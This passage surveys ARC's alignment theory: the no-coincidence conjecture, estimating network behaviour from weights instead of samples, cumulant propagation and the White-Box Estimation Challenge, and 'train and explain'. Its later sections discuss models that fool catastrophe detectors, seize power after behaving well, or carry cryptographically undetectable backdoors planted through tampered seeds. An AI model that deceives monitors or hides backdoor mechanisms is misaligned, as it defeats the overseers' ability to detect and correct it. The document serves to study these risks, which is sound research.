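Call C a false positive if P(C) is false but V accepts C with some advice. That advice and a violating input together form a short witness that C is a false positive. Deciding whether a circuit has a violation is NP-complete, so a polynomial-time translation turns each circuit C into a circuit f(C) that has a violation exactly when C is a false positive. The new verifier takes two advice strings and accepts C only if V accepts both C and f(C).

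Circuits that satisfy P(C) still pass. They are not false positives, so f(C) has no violation and V accepts f(C) when given the right advice. But a false positive now passes only if V also wrongly accepts f(C).

De Bona assumes that V rejects f(C) in at least a fixed share δ of these cases, and that one can find such a translation again after every improvement. Each round then multiplies the rate of false positives by at most 1 − δ. If δ is 0.1, 22 rounds are enough to reduce the rate from 1% to 0.1%. But if the translation takes quadratic time, each round squares the bound on the verifier's running time. After 22 rounds the bound is still polynomial, but its exponent is about 4 million times larger, which makes the method impractical.

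The assumption could also fail, because f(C) might have the kind of structure that makes V accept. De Bona thinks that translating each circuit into a SAT formula and back would probably remove such structure. Hilton replied that he saw no reason for the assumption to hold. He also found the amplified conjecture plausible when it allows such large computational resources, so deriving it would not make him doubt the original.

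A much more efficient amplification would be a serious problem for ARC. There are only exponentially many circuits of a given size, so a verifier whose error rate is below one divided by their number makes no errors. If the running time grew slowly enough as the error rate fell, such a verifier would still run in polynomial time, and the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP. De Bona described stronger assumptions that might imply this equivalence but called one of them quite optimistic, and an ARC researcher thought it unlikely that anyone could easily show it.

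### Random neural networks

ARC chose reversible circuits for convenience, but it wants to explain neural networks. Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, looked for random networks whose outputs on different inputs are nearly independent, as they are for random reversible circuits.

They scale the random weights so that the input to each unit keeps a variance of 1 from layer to layer. In a very wide network, the correlation k between a unit's values on two different inputs then changes at each layer according to a fixed formula, a sum of powers of k with no negative coefficients. If σ is the activation function and z is a standard normal variable, the constant term is

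E[σ(z)]² / E[σ(z)²]

Unless E[σ(z)] is zero, this term creates a correlation between inputs that had none. For ReLU this correlation is 1/π, or about 0.32, and it rises towards 1 with depth, so a deep random ReLU network gives nearly the same output for every input. Subtracting 1/√(2π), about 0.40, from ReLU makes its average zero. Each layer then multiplies a small correlation by about 0.73, so less than 5% of it remains after ten layers. Tanh already averages zero by symmetry. Dunbar and Aaronson's main theorem is that outputs become nearly independent exactly when the activation function is non-linear and averages zero.

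The theorem relies on an approximation that treats a wide network as almost Gaussian and ignores effects of order 1/n², where n is the width. This leaves a dependence of order 1/n between outputs. For random reversible circuits, the dependence is exponentially small, and Dunbar and Aaronson note that networks may need exponential width to match this.

A neural-network version of the conjecture uses random tanh networks with n inputs, n outputs and depth proportional to log n. A network has the relevant property if no input made up of 1s and −1s produces an output in which every number is negative. As in ARC's statement, the conjecture is that there is a polynomial-time verifier that accepts some short piece of advice for every network with the property, but accepts no advice for 99% of random networks.

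As stated, though, the property is not rare. There are 2^n such inputs, and if the outputs behave independently, each output is all negative with probability 2^−n. The expected number of violations is therefore 1, and about 37% of random networks have the property by chance. (These networks have no biases, so negating an input negates the output. This makes the outputs for x and −x dependent, but the result is still about 37%.) V therefore cannot accept advice for every network with the property while accepting none for 99% of random networks. Hilton says ARC would have to abandon the original conjecture if more than a tiny fraction of circuits satisfied P(C).

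This seems easy to repair by making the property concern only the first half of the outputs. The expected number of violations would then be 2^(n/2), and a network would almost never avoid all of them by chance. Dunbar and Aaronson say they are agnostic about whether their conjecture is true.

### Objections and attempts at refutation

As of late 2026, nobody seems to have published a proof or a refutation of ARC's conjecture. ARC formulated it in 2023, but by the time it published the statement, it had not worked on the conjecture directly for some time. Its later work relies more on the matching sampling principle, the subject of the next section. According to ARC, many theoretical computer scientists think the no-coincidence conjecture is false, and de Bona also leans towards thinking so.

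The undated notes *refuting NCP* try to find a counterexample among random logical formulas, with unsatisfiability as the surprising property. This looked promising because proofs that a random formula is unsatisfiable usually have to be exponentially long in known proof systems. But the notes conclude that such examples don't count, because the property has to be so improbable that no formula at all should have it by luck, and random formulas can be unsatisfiable by luck. *refuting NCP* guesses that the principle holds for many compressible systems, for uninteresting reasons, but not in general.

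In the forum discussion, one critic cited Gödel's speed-up theorem, which implies that some short provable statements have only astronomically long proofs. ARC replied that V does not have to read the advice as a proof. The critic answered that any fixed system of heuristic arguments would also have blind spots, and that most truths about simple programs have no explanation shorter than running them. Hilton's point about counting addresses part of this. A particular program that halts after exactly 100 steps is not an outrageous coincidence, because there are many programs and some must do so. The counting point doesn't address the worry about blind spots, which is essentially the claim that the conjecture is false.

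ARC's researchers also generated small reversible circuits that satisfy P(C) and found that the reason was obvious from looking at each circuit. This is some evidence for the conjecture, but weak evidence about large circuits, where the structure could be much harder to describe.

### If the conjecture is false

ARC writes that if the conjecture were refuted, it might lose faith that neural networks are explainable in its sense and turn to a new research direction. This would not apply to a refutation that exploited a flaw in the formal statement, although ARC considers the conjecture more likely to be true for an unsatisfying reason than false for one. Dunbar and Aaronson go further, writing that if the conjecture is false, this would be evidence that inscrutable circuits can be common, and we should then expect to find them inside AI models.

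The step to "common" seems too strong. The conjecture covers every circuit that satisfies P(C), so a sparse collection of unexplainable circuits is enough to make a given verifier fail. These circuits might be rare even among those that satisfy P(C), and training might never produce anything like them. ARC expects trained networks to have explanations because it believes that all surprising mathematical structure does. Refuting the conjecture would remove that general reason, but trained networks could still be explainable for reasons specific to them, such as being built up in small steps by gradient descent.

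A proof of the conjecture would also leave the question open for trained networks. ARC wants to explain why a network has a low average error on its training data, whereas P(C) is about avoiding an output on every input in a set. A commenter suggested a version for transformers with a low average error, but that is a separate conjecture. The conjecture also permits advice of any polynomial length, which can be far too long to use. If the length grew with the square of the network's size, the advice for a network with a billion parameters would run to about 10^18 symbols. ARC believes that advice of nearly linear length is probably enough, which is a stronger claim than the conjecture.

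## Estimating behaviour from weights instead of samples

The no-coincidence conjecture is about whether an explanation exists and does not specify how accurate an estimate based on it should be. In 2025 ARC adopted random sampling as the standard for accuracy. An estimator that computes a network's average behaviour from its weights should be at least as accurate as running the network on random inputs with the same amount of computation.

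ARC ultimately wants to estimate the probability of a catastrophe. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes a training scheme in which a detector C labels each output of a model M as catastrophic (1) or not (0). An optimiser searches for a distribution of inputs that makes catastrophes as likely as possible, while training changes M to make them as unlikely as possible. Both steps need the average of C(M(x)), which is the probability of a catastrophe, and estimating it by sampling takes far too many samples if catastrophes are rare. The scheme also needs a detector that a clever model cannot fool, which ARC treats as a separate problem.

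Suppose C outputs 1 only if three conditions all hold. Each holds with probability one in a million, and the structure of the model shows that they are independent. The probability of a catastrophe is then 10^−18. Estimating it by waiting for catastrophes would take about 10^18 samples, but estimating the three probabilities separately takes about 3 million. (That gives only a rough figure. An error of about 10% in each probability would take 300 million.)

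The saving depends on the independence assumption. Even a weak dependence could raise the probability to 10^−12, a million times the estimate, without showing up in the samples. Evidence for independence therefore has to come from the model's structure.

### The matching sampling principle

Let M be a network with parameters θ and a random input x. Averaging 1/ε² sampled outputs gives an expected squared error of ε² times the variance of a single output. ARC's first version of the matching sampling principle is that every architecture has an estimator G, and every θ has an advice string π of length at most proportional to that of θ, such that for every ε:

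- G runs in time O(Time(M)/ε²), where Time(M) is the time for one run of the network;
- the squared error of G is at most ε²·Var[M(x)];
- G is mechanistic.

ARC does not expect people to understand π, which may be as large and incomprehensible as the network itself. Only the algorithm G must be able to use it.

This version has a loophole, because π could simply contain the answer. ARC closes it by giving the network a second input c, the context. For instance, c might fix the topic of a prompt and x its wording. The advice cannot depend on c, and the error has to be small on average over random contexts:

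E_c[ (G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M(c, x)])² ] ≤ ε²·E_c[ Var_x[M(c, x)] ]

If c is 1,000 bits long, there are 2^1000 averages to estimate, far too many to list in π. ARC does not require G to be accurate for every c, because M might run c as a program on x, and G would then have to analyse arbitrary programs with no advice about them.

The word "mechanistic" has no formal definition. Loosely, ARC means that G deduces the average from the network's structure instead of inferring it from examples. ARC's rule of thumb, which it concedes is not entirely correct, is that a mechanistic estimator avoids random sampling. Such an estimator may still run the network on some inputs but must not generalise from them. Only this undefined requirement rules out sampling, which meets the other two conditions on average and needs no advice.

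### Why structure should be enough to keep up

ARC argues for the principle using a circuit with 100 input bits and one output bit. A simple heuristic argument gives an estimate of 0.5 for the average output, but the true average is 0.49. About 10,000 samples would reveal the difference. Such a difference is far too large to be chance over 2^100 inputs, so ARC expects there to be a reason for it.

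Perhaps several gates share inputs, which makes their outputs correlated, and the advice can describe the correlation. Or perhaps only ten of the input bits matter, and the circuit outputs 1 on 49% of their 1,024 combinations for no deeper reason. The advice can still list those ten bits. G then tries all 1,024 combinations and gets the exact answer with about a tenth of the samples.

If G has time to check only 512 of the combinations, it counts how many of those give 1 and assumes that half of the rest do. Its error is only slightly smaller than that of sampling. Because of such cases, the principle requires an estimator only to match sampling, not to beat it. ARC still expects an estimator that matches sampling on every network to do much better than sampling on highly structured networks, such as trained ones.

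### Why the principle does not make hard problems easy

A fast method that could always distinguish a tiny failure probability from zero would also solve 3-SAT quickly (see the section on statistical guarantees). A method that only has to match the accuracy of sampling does not need this ability, because the error it is allowed is too large to separate the two cases.

Suppose M outputs 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, and violations have probability p. The variance is p(1 − p), so the permitted squared error is about ε²p. An estimator that always returns 0 has a squared error of p², which is within the limit whenever p is below about ε². If M encodes a 3-SAT formula with 100 variables and a single satisfying assignment, p is 2^−100. An estimator with time for a million runs is allowed to return 0 for this formula, as it is for an unsatisfiable one. It has to distinguish the two only once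 it has time for about 2^100 runs, enough to try every assignment.

An estimator that only matches N samples therefore gives no assurance about failures much rarer than one in N. For rare failures, ARC is relying on good estimators to beat sampling on structured networks, which it expects but the principle does not guarantee.

### Rare outputs of small language models

The evidence from trained language models is less encouraging. Hilton argues that examining a model's internals is more promising for rare failures than only observing its outputs. He and Gabriel Wu tested both approaches on transformers with one to four layers, estimating how often random inputs lead the model to output a particular rare token.

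Their activation extrapolation methods fit a probability distribution to values inside the model and use its tail to estimate the probability of the rare output. The simplest uses the difference between the rare token's score and the highest score of any token. For illustration, suppose the rare token's score minus that of its strongest rival averages −10, with a standard deviation of 2. The model outputs the rare token when this difference exceeds 0, five standard deviations above the average. If the difference is Gaussian, this happens about three times in ten million, but a few hundred ordinary samples are enough to estimate the average and standard deviation.

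Importance sampling did better than activation extrapolation, and both did better than naive sampling. Extrapolation goes wrong if the inputs that produce the rare token do so through a mechanism that ordinary inputs don't activate. Importance sampling has to find inputs that cause the failure, so it can fail when the trigger is well hidden.

### An algorithm for wide random networks

ARC's clearest success so far is with untrained networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) considers networks with L hidden layers of n units each and no biases. The weights are drawn independently from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 2/n. The algorithm takes the weights of one such network and estimates the average of each output over Gaussian inputs.

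It is a form of cumulant propagation, and K is the highest order of cumulant it tracks throughout. For K = 2, it tracks averages and covariances:

1. Start from the inputs, which have mean 0, variance 1 and no covariance.
2. At each weight matrix W, replace the vector of means μ by Wμ and the covariance matrix Σ by WΣWᵀ. This step is exact.
3. At each ReLU, treat the unit's input as a Gaussian with the current mean and variance. Calculate the mean and variance of the unit's output from standard formulas.
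4. For each pair of different units, multiply the covariance of their inputs by the probability that each unit is active. The result approximates the covariance of their outputs.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for every hidden layer, apply the last weight matrix, and return the means.

This method estimates the network's average output without running it on any input. In the small network from earlier sections, Gaussian inputs give z1 and z2 variances of 2 and a covariance of zero. Each hidden unit then has a mean of 1/√π, or about 0.564, so y has a mean of about 1.128. The calculation is exact because z1 and z2 really are Gaussian.

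Errors begin in the second hidden layer. Suppose we add a unit that computes ReLU(h1 − h2). Its input has mean 0 and variance 1.36. If that input were Gaussian, the ReLU would average 0.466, but the true average is 0.399. The input is far from Gaussian, since h1 and h2 are both zero a quarter of the time.

In a wide random network, each unit in the second layer sums hundreds of small terms instead of two, so the sum is close to Gaussian by the central limit theorem. Third- and higher-order cumulants measure the remaining deviation, and they shrink as the width grows. Tracking them reduces the error further. To carry them through a ReLU, the algorithm replaces the ReLU with the polynomial that best approximates it for Gaussian inputs.

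Two details turned out to be essential. First, the algorithm needs a separate calculation for variances, as in step 3, and for every higher cumulant in which the same unit appears more than once. This is because step 4 keeps only the first term of a series in powers of the covariance. That works for two different units, whose covariance is typically about 1/√n, but a unit's covariance with itself is its variance, which does not shrink with width. Second, if K is odd, the algorithm also keeps one summary number from the next order up, such as the total variance of the layer when K = 1. When Wu and colleagues left out both details, the error no longer shrank with width and the method could not compete with sampling.

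### Running time and what the theorems assume

The cumulants of order K form a table with n^K entries, and propagating it through a layer takes time proportional to n^(K+1). The resulting mean squared error is of order 1/n^K. For K ≥ 3, the algorithm can store the table in a factorised form with n^(K−1) entries, which saves a factor of n without changing the estimate.

The factorised algorithm takes O(n/ε²) time to reach a mean squared error of order ε². Sampling takes O(n²/ε²) time to reach the same error, because it needs 1/ε² runs and each run multiplies vectors by n × n matrices. The factorised algorithm is therefore faster by a factor of n, up to a constant.

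The proof assumes the depth stays fixed while the width grows, and that activation functions are polynomials. ReLU is not a polynomial, but Wu and colleagues believe the result extends to it. The target ε² must be of order 1/n² or smaller, but no smaller than some fixed power of 1/n, so the theorem does not cover a network of fixed width as the required error goes to zero. The error is also averaged over random weights, so the estimate for a particular network can be worse.

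Poor scaling with depth is a serious weakness that fixing the depth hides. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the mean squared error grows like (L/n)^K, and their experiments roughly fit this. Doubling the depth would then multiply the error by 8 for K = 3, whereas sampling error does not increase with depth. The factorised algorithm's running time also grows with the square of the depth.

### Tests at width 256

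Wu and colleagues tested the algorithm on ReLU networks, using about 17 billion samples per network to obtain the true averages. On networks with four hidden layers of width 256, the best versions beat sampling across amounts of computation spanning seven orders of magnitude. In some cases they reached the same mean squared error as sampling with less than a hundredth of the computation.

The advantage shrank quickly with depth, from a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers to between 10 and 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, the algorithm did worse than sampling once K reached 4. It also did poorly in narrow networks, where tracking more cumulants could increase the error. Results for the activation functions GELU and tanh were similar to those for ReLU.

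Quasi-Monte Carlo sampling, which spreads its inputs more evenly than random draws, improved on ordinary sampling by a factor of 1 to 10, but this did not close the gap.

These comparisons count arithmetic operations, excluding redundant ones that the code performs but a better implementation could skip. When compared by running time on GPUs, the algorithm still beat sampling with two hidden layers but generally did less well. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* acknowledges that the algorithm is often slower than sampling in practice. Wu and colleagues attribute the slowness to unoptimised Python code, which takes most of the running time but does a small share of the arithmetic. They expect a better implementation to fix this, but nobody has shown it yet.

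### Rare events in random networks

The test on low probabilities is the most relevant to safety. Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU with a threshold that outputs 1 if its input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, so that the average output is a probability. They used networks with four hidden layers of width 256. Setting K = 3 took about as much computation as N = 5,695 samples.

At probabilities 100 times below 1/N, or about one in 570,000, the algorithm's relative error was under 30%. Naive sampling would have a relative error of about 1,000% there, because it usually returns 0 but gives an estimate about 100 times too high when a sample does exceed the threshold. Always guessing 0 would do better, with a relative error of 100%.

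Sampling followed by extrapolation is a fairer comparison. One baseline used samples to estimate the mean, variance and third cumulant of the threshold's input, then calculated the probability in the same way as the algorithm. It came second to the algorithm, which suggests that the algorithm's cumulants were more accurate than the sampled ones. A Gaussian extrapolation, which ignores the third cumulant, did worse. The algorithm beat every baseline until the probability was nearly 10,000 times smaller than 1/N. Below that, no method did much better than guessing 0.

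The 30% is an average over networks with similar probabilities and does not bound the error for any one of them. The event is also a favourable case for the algorithm, because it happens when a nearly Gaussian quantity takes an extreme value, and a few cumulants describe that tail well. A planted backdoor that responds to one input in a trillion would hardly change those cumulants, so this test is no evidence that the algorithm would detect it.

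### Training on an estimate

The estimates are smooth functions of the weights, so gradient descent can minimise them directly, and ARC hopes to train models this way. Ordinary training may never sample a rare dangerous event, but an estimate derived from the weights could include the event's probability, so training on it could make the event less likely.

Wu and colleagues tried this on a distillation task, in which a student network of width 8 learns to imitate a random teacher of width 16. Both networks had four hidden layers, and the loss was the average squared difference between their outputs. The team treated the two as one large network and used covariance propagation to compute the means, variances and covariances that the loss depends on. For comparison, they trained a student on batches of 36 random inputs, which took about the same computation per step.

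The student learned from the estimated loss, but slightly less efficiently than with ordinary training. One likely reason is that the algorithm is designed for random weights, and training makes the weights less random. Another is that its errors are systematic, so they can keep pushing the weights in the same wrong direction, whereas errors from random batches partly cancel over many steps.

### Products of random functions

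ARC has also matched sampling on problems that do not involve deep networks. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* covers averages of the form

E_x[ F(c1, x)·F(c2, x) ⋯ F(ck, x) ]

where c1 to ck are random. If each factor is 1 when x satisfies a random three-literal clause and 0 otherwise, the average is the share of assignments that satisfy a random 3-SAT formula. If each factor is 1 when x lies on one side of a random plane through the origin, it is the probability that x lies on the chosen side of all k planes. That is also the probability that all k units of a one-layer ReLU network are active.

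The method multiplies in one factor at a time and simplifies the result after each step, so that the expression never becomes too large. Take two planes whose perpendicular unit vectors v1 and v2 are 60° apart. The true probability of being on the chosen side of both is 1/3, but presuming independence gives 1/4. The best linear approximation to the first factor is

1/2 + (v1·x)/√(2π)

Multiplying this by the second factor and averaging gives 1/4 + 1/(4π), or about 0.330. Higher-degree polynomials give more accurate results but take longer to compute.

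When simplifying the expression, the important choice is which parts to discard. The factors still to come are random, but their distribution is known, so ARC can work out which parts are likely to affect the final average and keep only those. These calculations are manageable when the problem has enough symmetry. For the planes and for random 3-SAT, the method roughly matches or beats sampling, up to logarithmic factors. For the permanents of random matrices of zeros and ones, it falls further short of sampling.

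This does not conflict with the hardness of counting satisfying assignments, because the formulas are random and the method only has to be about as accurate as sampling.

### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

In May 2026, ARC and the competition platform AIcrowd invited others to improve on the algorithm for random networks. Entrants in the White-Box Estimation Challenge submit a program that receives the weights of a random ReLU network and estimates the average activation of each unit in the last layer. The program may use any method, including sampling, within a fixed budget of arithmetic operations. AIcrowd wrote that the best possible algorithms should be mechanistic, but left that to be settled by the entrants' scores.

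AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) reports that the best-performing methods in the first phase tended to be variations of sampling. The networks were 256 units wide and 32 layers deep, and the budget was enough to run each one on about 65,000 inputs. AIcrowd was still re-evaluating the entries on unseen networks when it published this, so the result was not yet official.

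One such variation is a published entry, *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026), which runs every network on the same fixed set of input directions. These networks have no biases, so doubling an input doubles every activation, and only the input's direction needs averaging. The directions are chosen so that averaging over them is exact for all polynomials up to degree five. On the 50 public networks, the entry's mean squared error was 2.7 times lower than the Monte Carlo reference's, and its competition score, which also rewards unused budget, was 4.2 times better.

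Published entries may not be typical of the best ones. *A technique census of Phase 1*, a participant's survey of the write-ups, calls them a heavily selected sample. One entrant looked through 1,405 graded submissions and found that 864 scored better than the entrant's own, and nearly all of those were undocumented.

Cumulant propagation probably fell behind because of depth. Its conjectured error depends on L/n, the ratio of depth to width, which was 1/64 in Wu and colleagues' four-layer tests but 1/8 in the first phase. For the second phase, AIcrowd switched to networks 1,024 units wide and 16 layers deep, which brings the ratio back to 1/64. The stated aim was to make methods like cumulant propagation more competitive.

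Even so, entrants cannot reuse the published algorithm unchanged, because the factorised version with K = 3 would use about four times the second phase's budget, according to Wu and colleagues' operation counts. Submissions close on 17 October 2026.

### From random to trained networks

The main results on wide networks all concern random weights, not the trained weights of deployed networks. ARC compares these results to the base case of a proof by induction. Every network starts out random, so an estimator has to handle that case first. ARC expects the step to trained networks to be much harder.

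Training can make particular high-order cumulants large. If a unit responds only when ten other units are active together, its behaviour may depend on a tenth-order cumulant, and a layer of 256 units has more than 10^17 of those. That is too many to track, but an algorithm that tracks only the lowest orders would miss the one that matters. ARC suspects that an advice string, updated at each training step, could list the cumulants worth tracking.

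ARC has made partial progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer, a random first layer of weights and a trained second layer. The trained weights could be anything, so the largest cumulants need not be the low-order ones. ARC writes the input to the final unit as a polynomial in the network's inputs, with the coefficients supplied as advice. The cumulants are then infinite sums that depend on those coefficients. ARC could approximate these sums by brute force if the hidden layer was enormous compared with the input, but in 2025 it was still looking for an efficient method for less extreme cases.

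Simple versions of the approach have worked on some trained networks. Wu and colleagues cite Fischer and colleagues (2022), who trained small models on tasks such as MNIST by propagating means and covariances. ARC's heuristic estimate for a trained Max-of-K model only had to beat a loose proof, which is much easier than beating sampling.

The algorithm also needs a formula for the input distribution, and none exists for photographs or user prompts. ARC suggests placing a generative model in front of the network to turn random noise into, for example, a picture of an animal. The estimate would then apply to the generated pictures, and its relevance to real ones would depend on how well the generator imitates them.

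Wu and colleagues conjecture that a mechanistic method can match any estimation procedure if it also has access to the process that selected the network's weights. Such a method could, for example, predict how often one chess-playing network beats another without having them play. They call the conjecture bold, and even for random networks they do not know how to match sampling when the depth grows without limit or the width stays small.

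## Finding explanations, and models that conceal their structure

An explanation can exist without anyone being able to find it. Suppose the behaviour of a circuit depends on the two prime factors of a 600-digit number. The factors are a short explanation that anyone can check by multiplying them together. Nobody knows a practical way to recover them from the product, though the person who built the circuit could have written them down.

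Likewise, under the matching sampling principle, a good advice string π exists for every network, but the principle gives no way to find one. ARC hopes to obtain π by watching the network train.

### Explaining a network while it trains

ARC calls this version of the principle "train and explain". A training algorithm T turns a random seed s into the network's parameters, θ = T(s). The seed contains every random choice made during training, such as the initial weights and the selection of examples at each step. For every T there should be an explainer E that takes the same seed, returns the advice π = E(s), and satisfies

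Time(E) ≤ O(Time(T))

The estimator must then match the accuracy of sampling on average over random contexts and random seeds.

Because E has the seed, it can follow every change that training makes to the weights. ARC imagines E building up π step by step as gradient descent builds up θ. If E takes as long as T, the total computation doubles, which ARC considers a small increase for avoiding a catastrophe. The formula allows any constant factor, however, so the increase could be much larger.

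The developer would then train the model until the catastrophe probability estimated with π is acceptably low, according to ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), one researcher's personal account.

ARC's director thinks it very likely that explanations exist, but more likely than not that finding them is much harder than finding the behaviour they explain. The argument for optimism is that mathematicians found thousands of surprising phenomena by hand and could reliably explain them by hand. If gradient descent can find much more complex behaviours, perhaps it can find their explanations too.

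The explainer also has to run from the start of training. Companies often build a new model by training an existing one further. If nobody ran an explainer during the original training, and the records are not good enough to replay that training, the developer might have to train the new model from scratch.

### Advice that nobody can check

The verifier for the permutation networks was sound for every explanation π, so a false one could only loosen its bound. ARC does not require such soundness here. Its estimator may assume that π is correct, so a false π can make the estimate wrong.

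ARC's reason is that some facts about a network have no short, checkable explanation. Suppose there are 2^1000 functions, each labelled by a 1,000-bit θ and each assigning a random 0 or 1 to each of about a million (2^20) inputs. A typical function's average output is within 0.001 of ½. If someone searches all the functions and keeps the one with the highest average, that average would be about 0.518, and the search would be the only reason for it.

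Sampling 10,000 inputs gives a standard error of 0.005, which is small enough to detect the difference. A mechanistic estimator that checks 10,000 inputs, but does not extrapolate from them to the rest, still returns about 0.500. To match sampling, it needs a π that includes the claim that someone selected this function for its high average. It cannot check that claim without running the function on a large share of the inputs.

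ARC considered requiring the advice to be checkable and, in return, multiplying the estimator's time by the length of θ. In the example, that would allow 10 million runs, enough to try every input. For a network with a billion parameters, the factor would be at least a billion, which ARC does not expect to be practical.

ARC also argues that checking is unnecessary if E is known to work for the training algorithm, because the accuracy then follows from having run E. But the guarantee then depends on how the advice string π was produced, so a regulator who receives π and finished weights from a supplier has to trust that the supplier ran E on the real training run and did not alter the result. The guarantee is also an average over random seeds, so it does not cover a seed that someone chose.

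### What an explainer might leave out

A researcher who left ARC in January 2025 has published a detailed critique of the plan. The critique begins with facts that nothing inside the model explains. For example, GPT-2 continues "Barack" with "Obama" because its training text did, and an explainer has to accept this as given. But the explainer must not accept "the model behaves well when asked to" as given, because that also describes a model that behaves well only until it can seize power.

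The explainer needs a rule for which facts to break down further, and the obvious rules fail. Suppose a model encodes the facts that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth but does not connect them. If the rule rewards deeper explanations, the explainer may use up its budget deriving the theory of gravity. If the rule rewards only explanations of the model's performance, the explainer gets no reward for describing a hidden plan that has not yet affected any output. A rare, dangerous mechanism is then the part most likely to be left out, and the resulting estimate does not show that it is missing.

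*A bird's eye view of ARC's research* had listed this problem as an open subproblem called "capacity allocation". One idea was to work backwards from a catastrophe detector and explain only the parts of the model that affect the detector's output. According to the former researcher, ARC had no method for doing this. Suppose the model is a fast chess network and the detector checks its moves by exhaustive search. The two usually pick the same best move, but it is hard to see which neurons would correspond to which steps of the search.

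Explanations that refer to goals are another difficulty. The explanation "the guard is competent and wants the cameras to show a diamond" predicts the footage equally well whether the guard protects the diamond or tampers with the cameras. But when a model hires people or uses other AI systems, a concise explanation seems to need such statements.

One defender of ARC replied that gradient descent already solves a similar allocation problem when it determines which facts a model memorises and which the model derives from something more general. The defender suggested that an explainer trained in parallel might inherit this allocation. The former researcher answered that gradient descent only has to produce good performance, whereas the explainer must reliably cover scheming, which may contribute nothing to performance.

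### ARC's replies in 2026

ARC has since changed the plan and says it no longer needs anything like capacity allocation to explain computations. The explainer should describe all the structure that training puts into the network. Unstructured details need no space in π, because the estimator works them out when it has more computing time.

ARC once feared it would have to accept facts such as "a queen is worth nine pawns" as given. It now expects an estimator to predict how much losing the queen lowers a chess network's chance of winning more accurately than playing out sample games would.

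Facts about the outside world would still come from data. We can't calculate from a chatbot's weights how often people ask it for homework help. ARC considers it safe to learn such things from samples because, data poisoning aside, nobody has optimised the world to fool us, whereas training has optimised the weights to look good. The explainer would also be biased towards simple facts, such as "Obama follows Barack", which takes very few parameters to represent. The claim "this model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model itself.

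If this works, it answers the objection about omissions. Gradient descent must have produced any dangerous mechanism in the weights, so an exhaustive record of the learned structure would include it. But an exhaustive record is much harder to produce than a selective one, and ARC agrees that the plan is now more ambitious. If the explainer falls even slightly short, the objection applies again. ARC still has to choose which facts about the data to model. It proposes to learn whatever is needed to predict the training loss, but has not tested this.

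Even a complete explanation may not help with some triggers. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number whose prime factors nobody knows. If a model behaves well until its input contains those factors, the probability of a catastrophe is astronomically small on any distribution of inputs that people can generate today. Training the model to lower that probability would have almost no effect. ARC wants to handle such cases with distributions that people can describe but not sample from. The former researcher knew of no worked-out proposal for this.

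### The missing example

ARC does not yet know how to write structure down as advice. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* says that ARC does not fully understand any non-trivial problem of this type, and that continued failure to find good toy examples would be a huge red flag.

The current best guess is that advice should be a form of compression. If only one in 2^k settings of the weights has some strange property, one can describe such a setting with about k fewer bits by giving its position in a list of all such settings. But compiling that list may take exponential time, so useful advice also has to be fast to decompress.

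AlphaZero, a network that learned to play games without human examples, illustrates the trade-off between a program's length and its running time. The rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed determine every weight, so a short program can describe the whole network, but running it means repeating the training. ARC suggests that the advice might be a series of programs, each longer but faster than the one before, though it does not know whether this would work.

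ARC also said in 2026 that it could not yet explain even the simplest trained networks to its own standard. Its director gives the most ambitious goals about a 10% chance of success before AI systems make ARC's researchers obsolete. The director also sees a significant chance that a failure would become clear within a year. The former researcher puts the chance of success at about zero.

### The right answer for the wrong reason

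A catastrophe detector is no use if the model can fool it. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* illustrates this with a diamond in a vault and a model that predicts what the vault's cameras will show. The model may predict that the cameras will show the diamond either because it will still be there or because someone will tamper with the cameras.

Mechanistic anomaly detection would start from an explanation of why the cameras normally show a diamond, and raise an alarm when they show one for a different reason. ARC's plan adds a term A(x), which is 1 if the catastrophe detector C finds the model's output safe for an unusual reason. Instead of the average of C(M(x)), the detector's verdict, training would minimise the average of

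max( C(M(x)), A(x) )

so that fooling the detector costs the model as much as an obvious catastrophe.

"The usual reason" is hard to define. A narrow definition causes a false alarm when a guard defeats a robber with a new kind of drill. A broad one may miss a model that has been seeking power all along, because it behaves well during training and attacks later for that same reason.

ARC has considered detecting tampering by the inconsistencies that partial tampering produces. If someone tampers with only one of two cameras, the pictures disagree. If an honest guard does only half the job, the diamond may disappear, but the pictures still agree. This test fails if the robber also tampers with the cameras, because the pictures then also disagree when the guard protects only one camera. The former researcher reports that ARC had no solution to this problem.

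ARC concedes that nobody has turned mechanistic anomaly detection into a well-defined mathematical conjecture. *A Mike's-Eye View* cannot say how it would work, doubts that anyone at ARC can, and describes it as mostly set aside for now.

Simpler detectors look for unusual activity inside a model without first explaining its normal behaviour. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* tested many of them in 2025. Some worked very well on particular tasks, but none was effective on all the models and tasks.

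### Backdoors that inspection cannot find

Nobody yet knows how to find explanations. Cryptography suggests that for some models no efficient method exists, at least for someone who sees only the finished weights.

A backdoor makes a model misbehave when its input contains a secret trigger. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a malicious trainer can plant backdoors that no efficient algorithm can detect. The strength of the result depends on what the inspector can see.

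- If the inspector can only run the model, the trainer can backdoor any model undetectably. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) notes that this requires only that one-way functions exist. These are functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and most of cryptography depends on them.
- If the inspector also sees the weights and the training data, the proof covers only certain models that learn from random features. It assumes that a statistical problem called sparse PCA, which involves finding a faint pattern in a few coordinates of noisy data, is hard. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that the result applies to single-layer networks whose weights come from a known random distribution, which is not true of pretrained models.

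In the second case, the trainer can follow the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data and tamper only with the random numbers. This matters for "train and explain" because its guarantee is an average over truly random seeds. With a tampered seed, the training run given to the explainer may look ordinary, and detecting the backdoor would also require checking where the seed came from.

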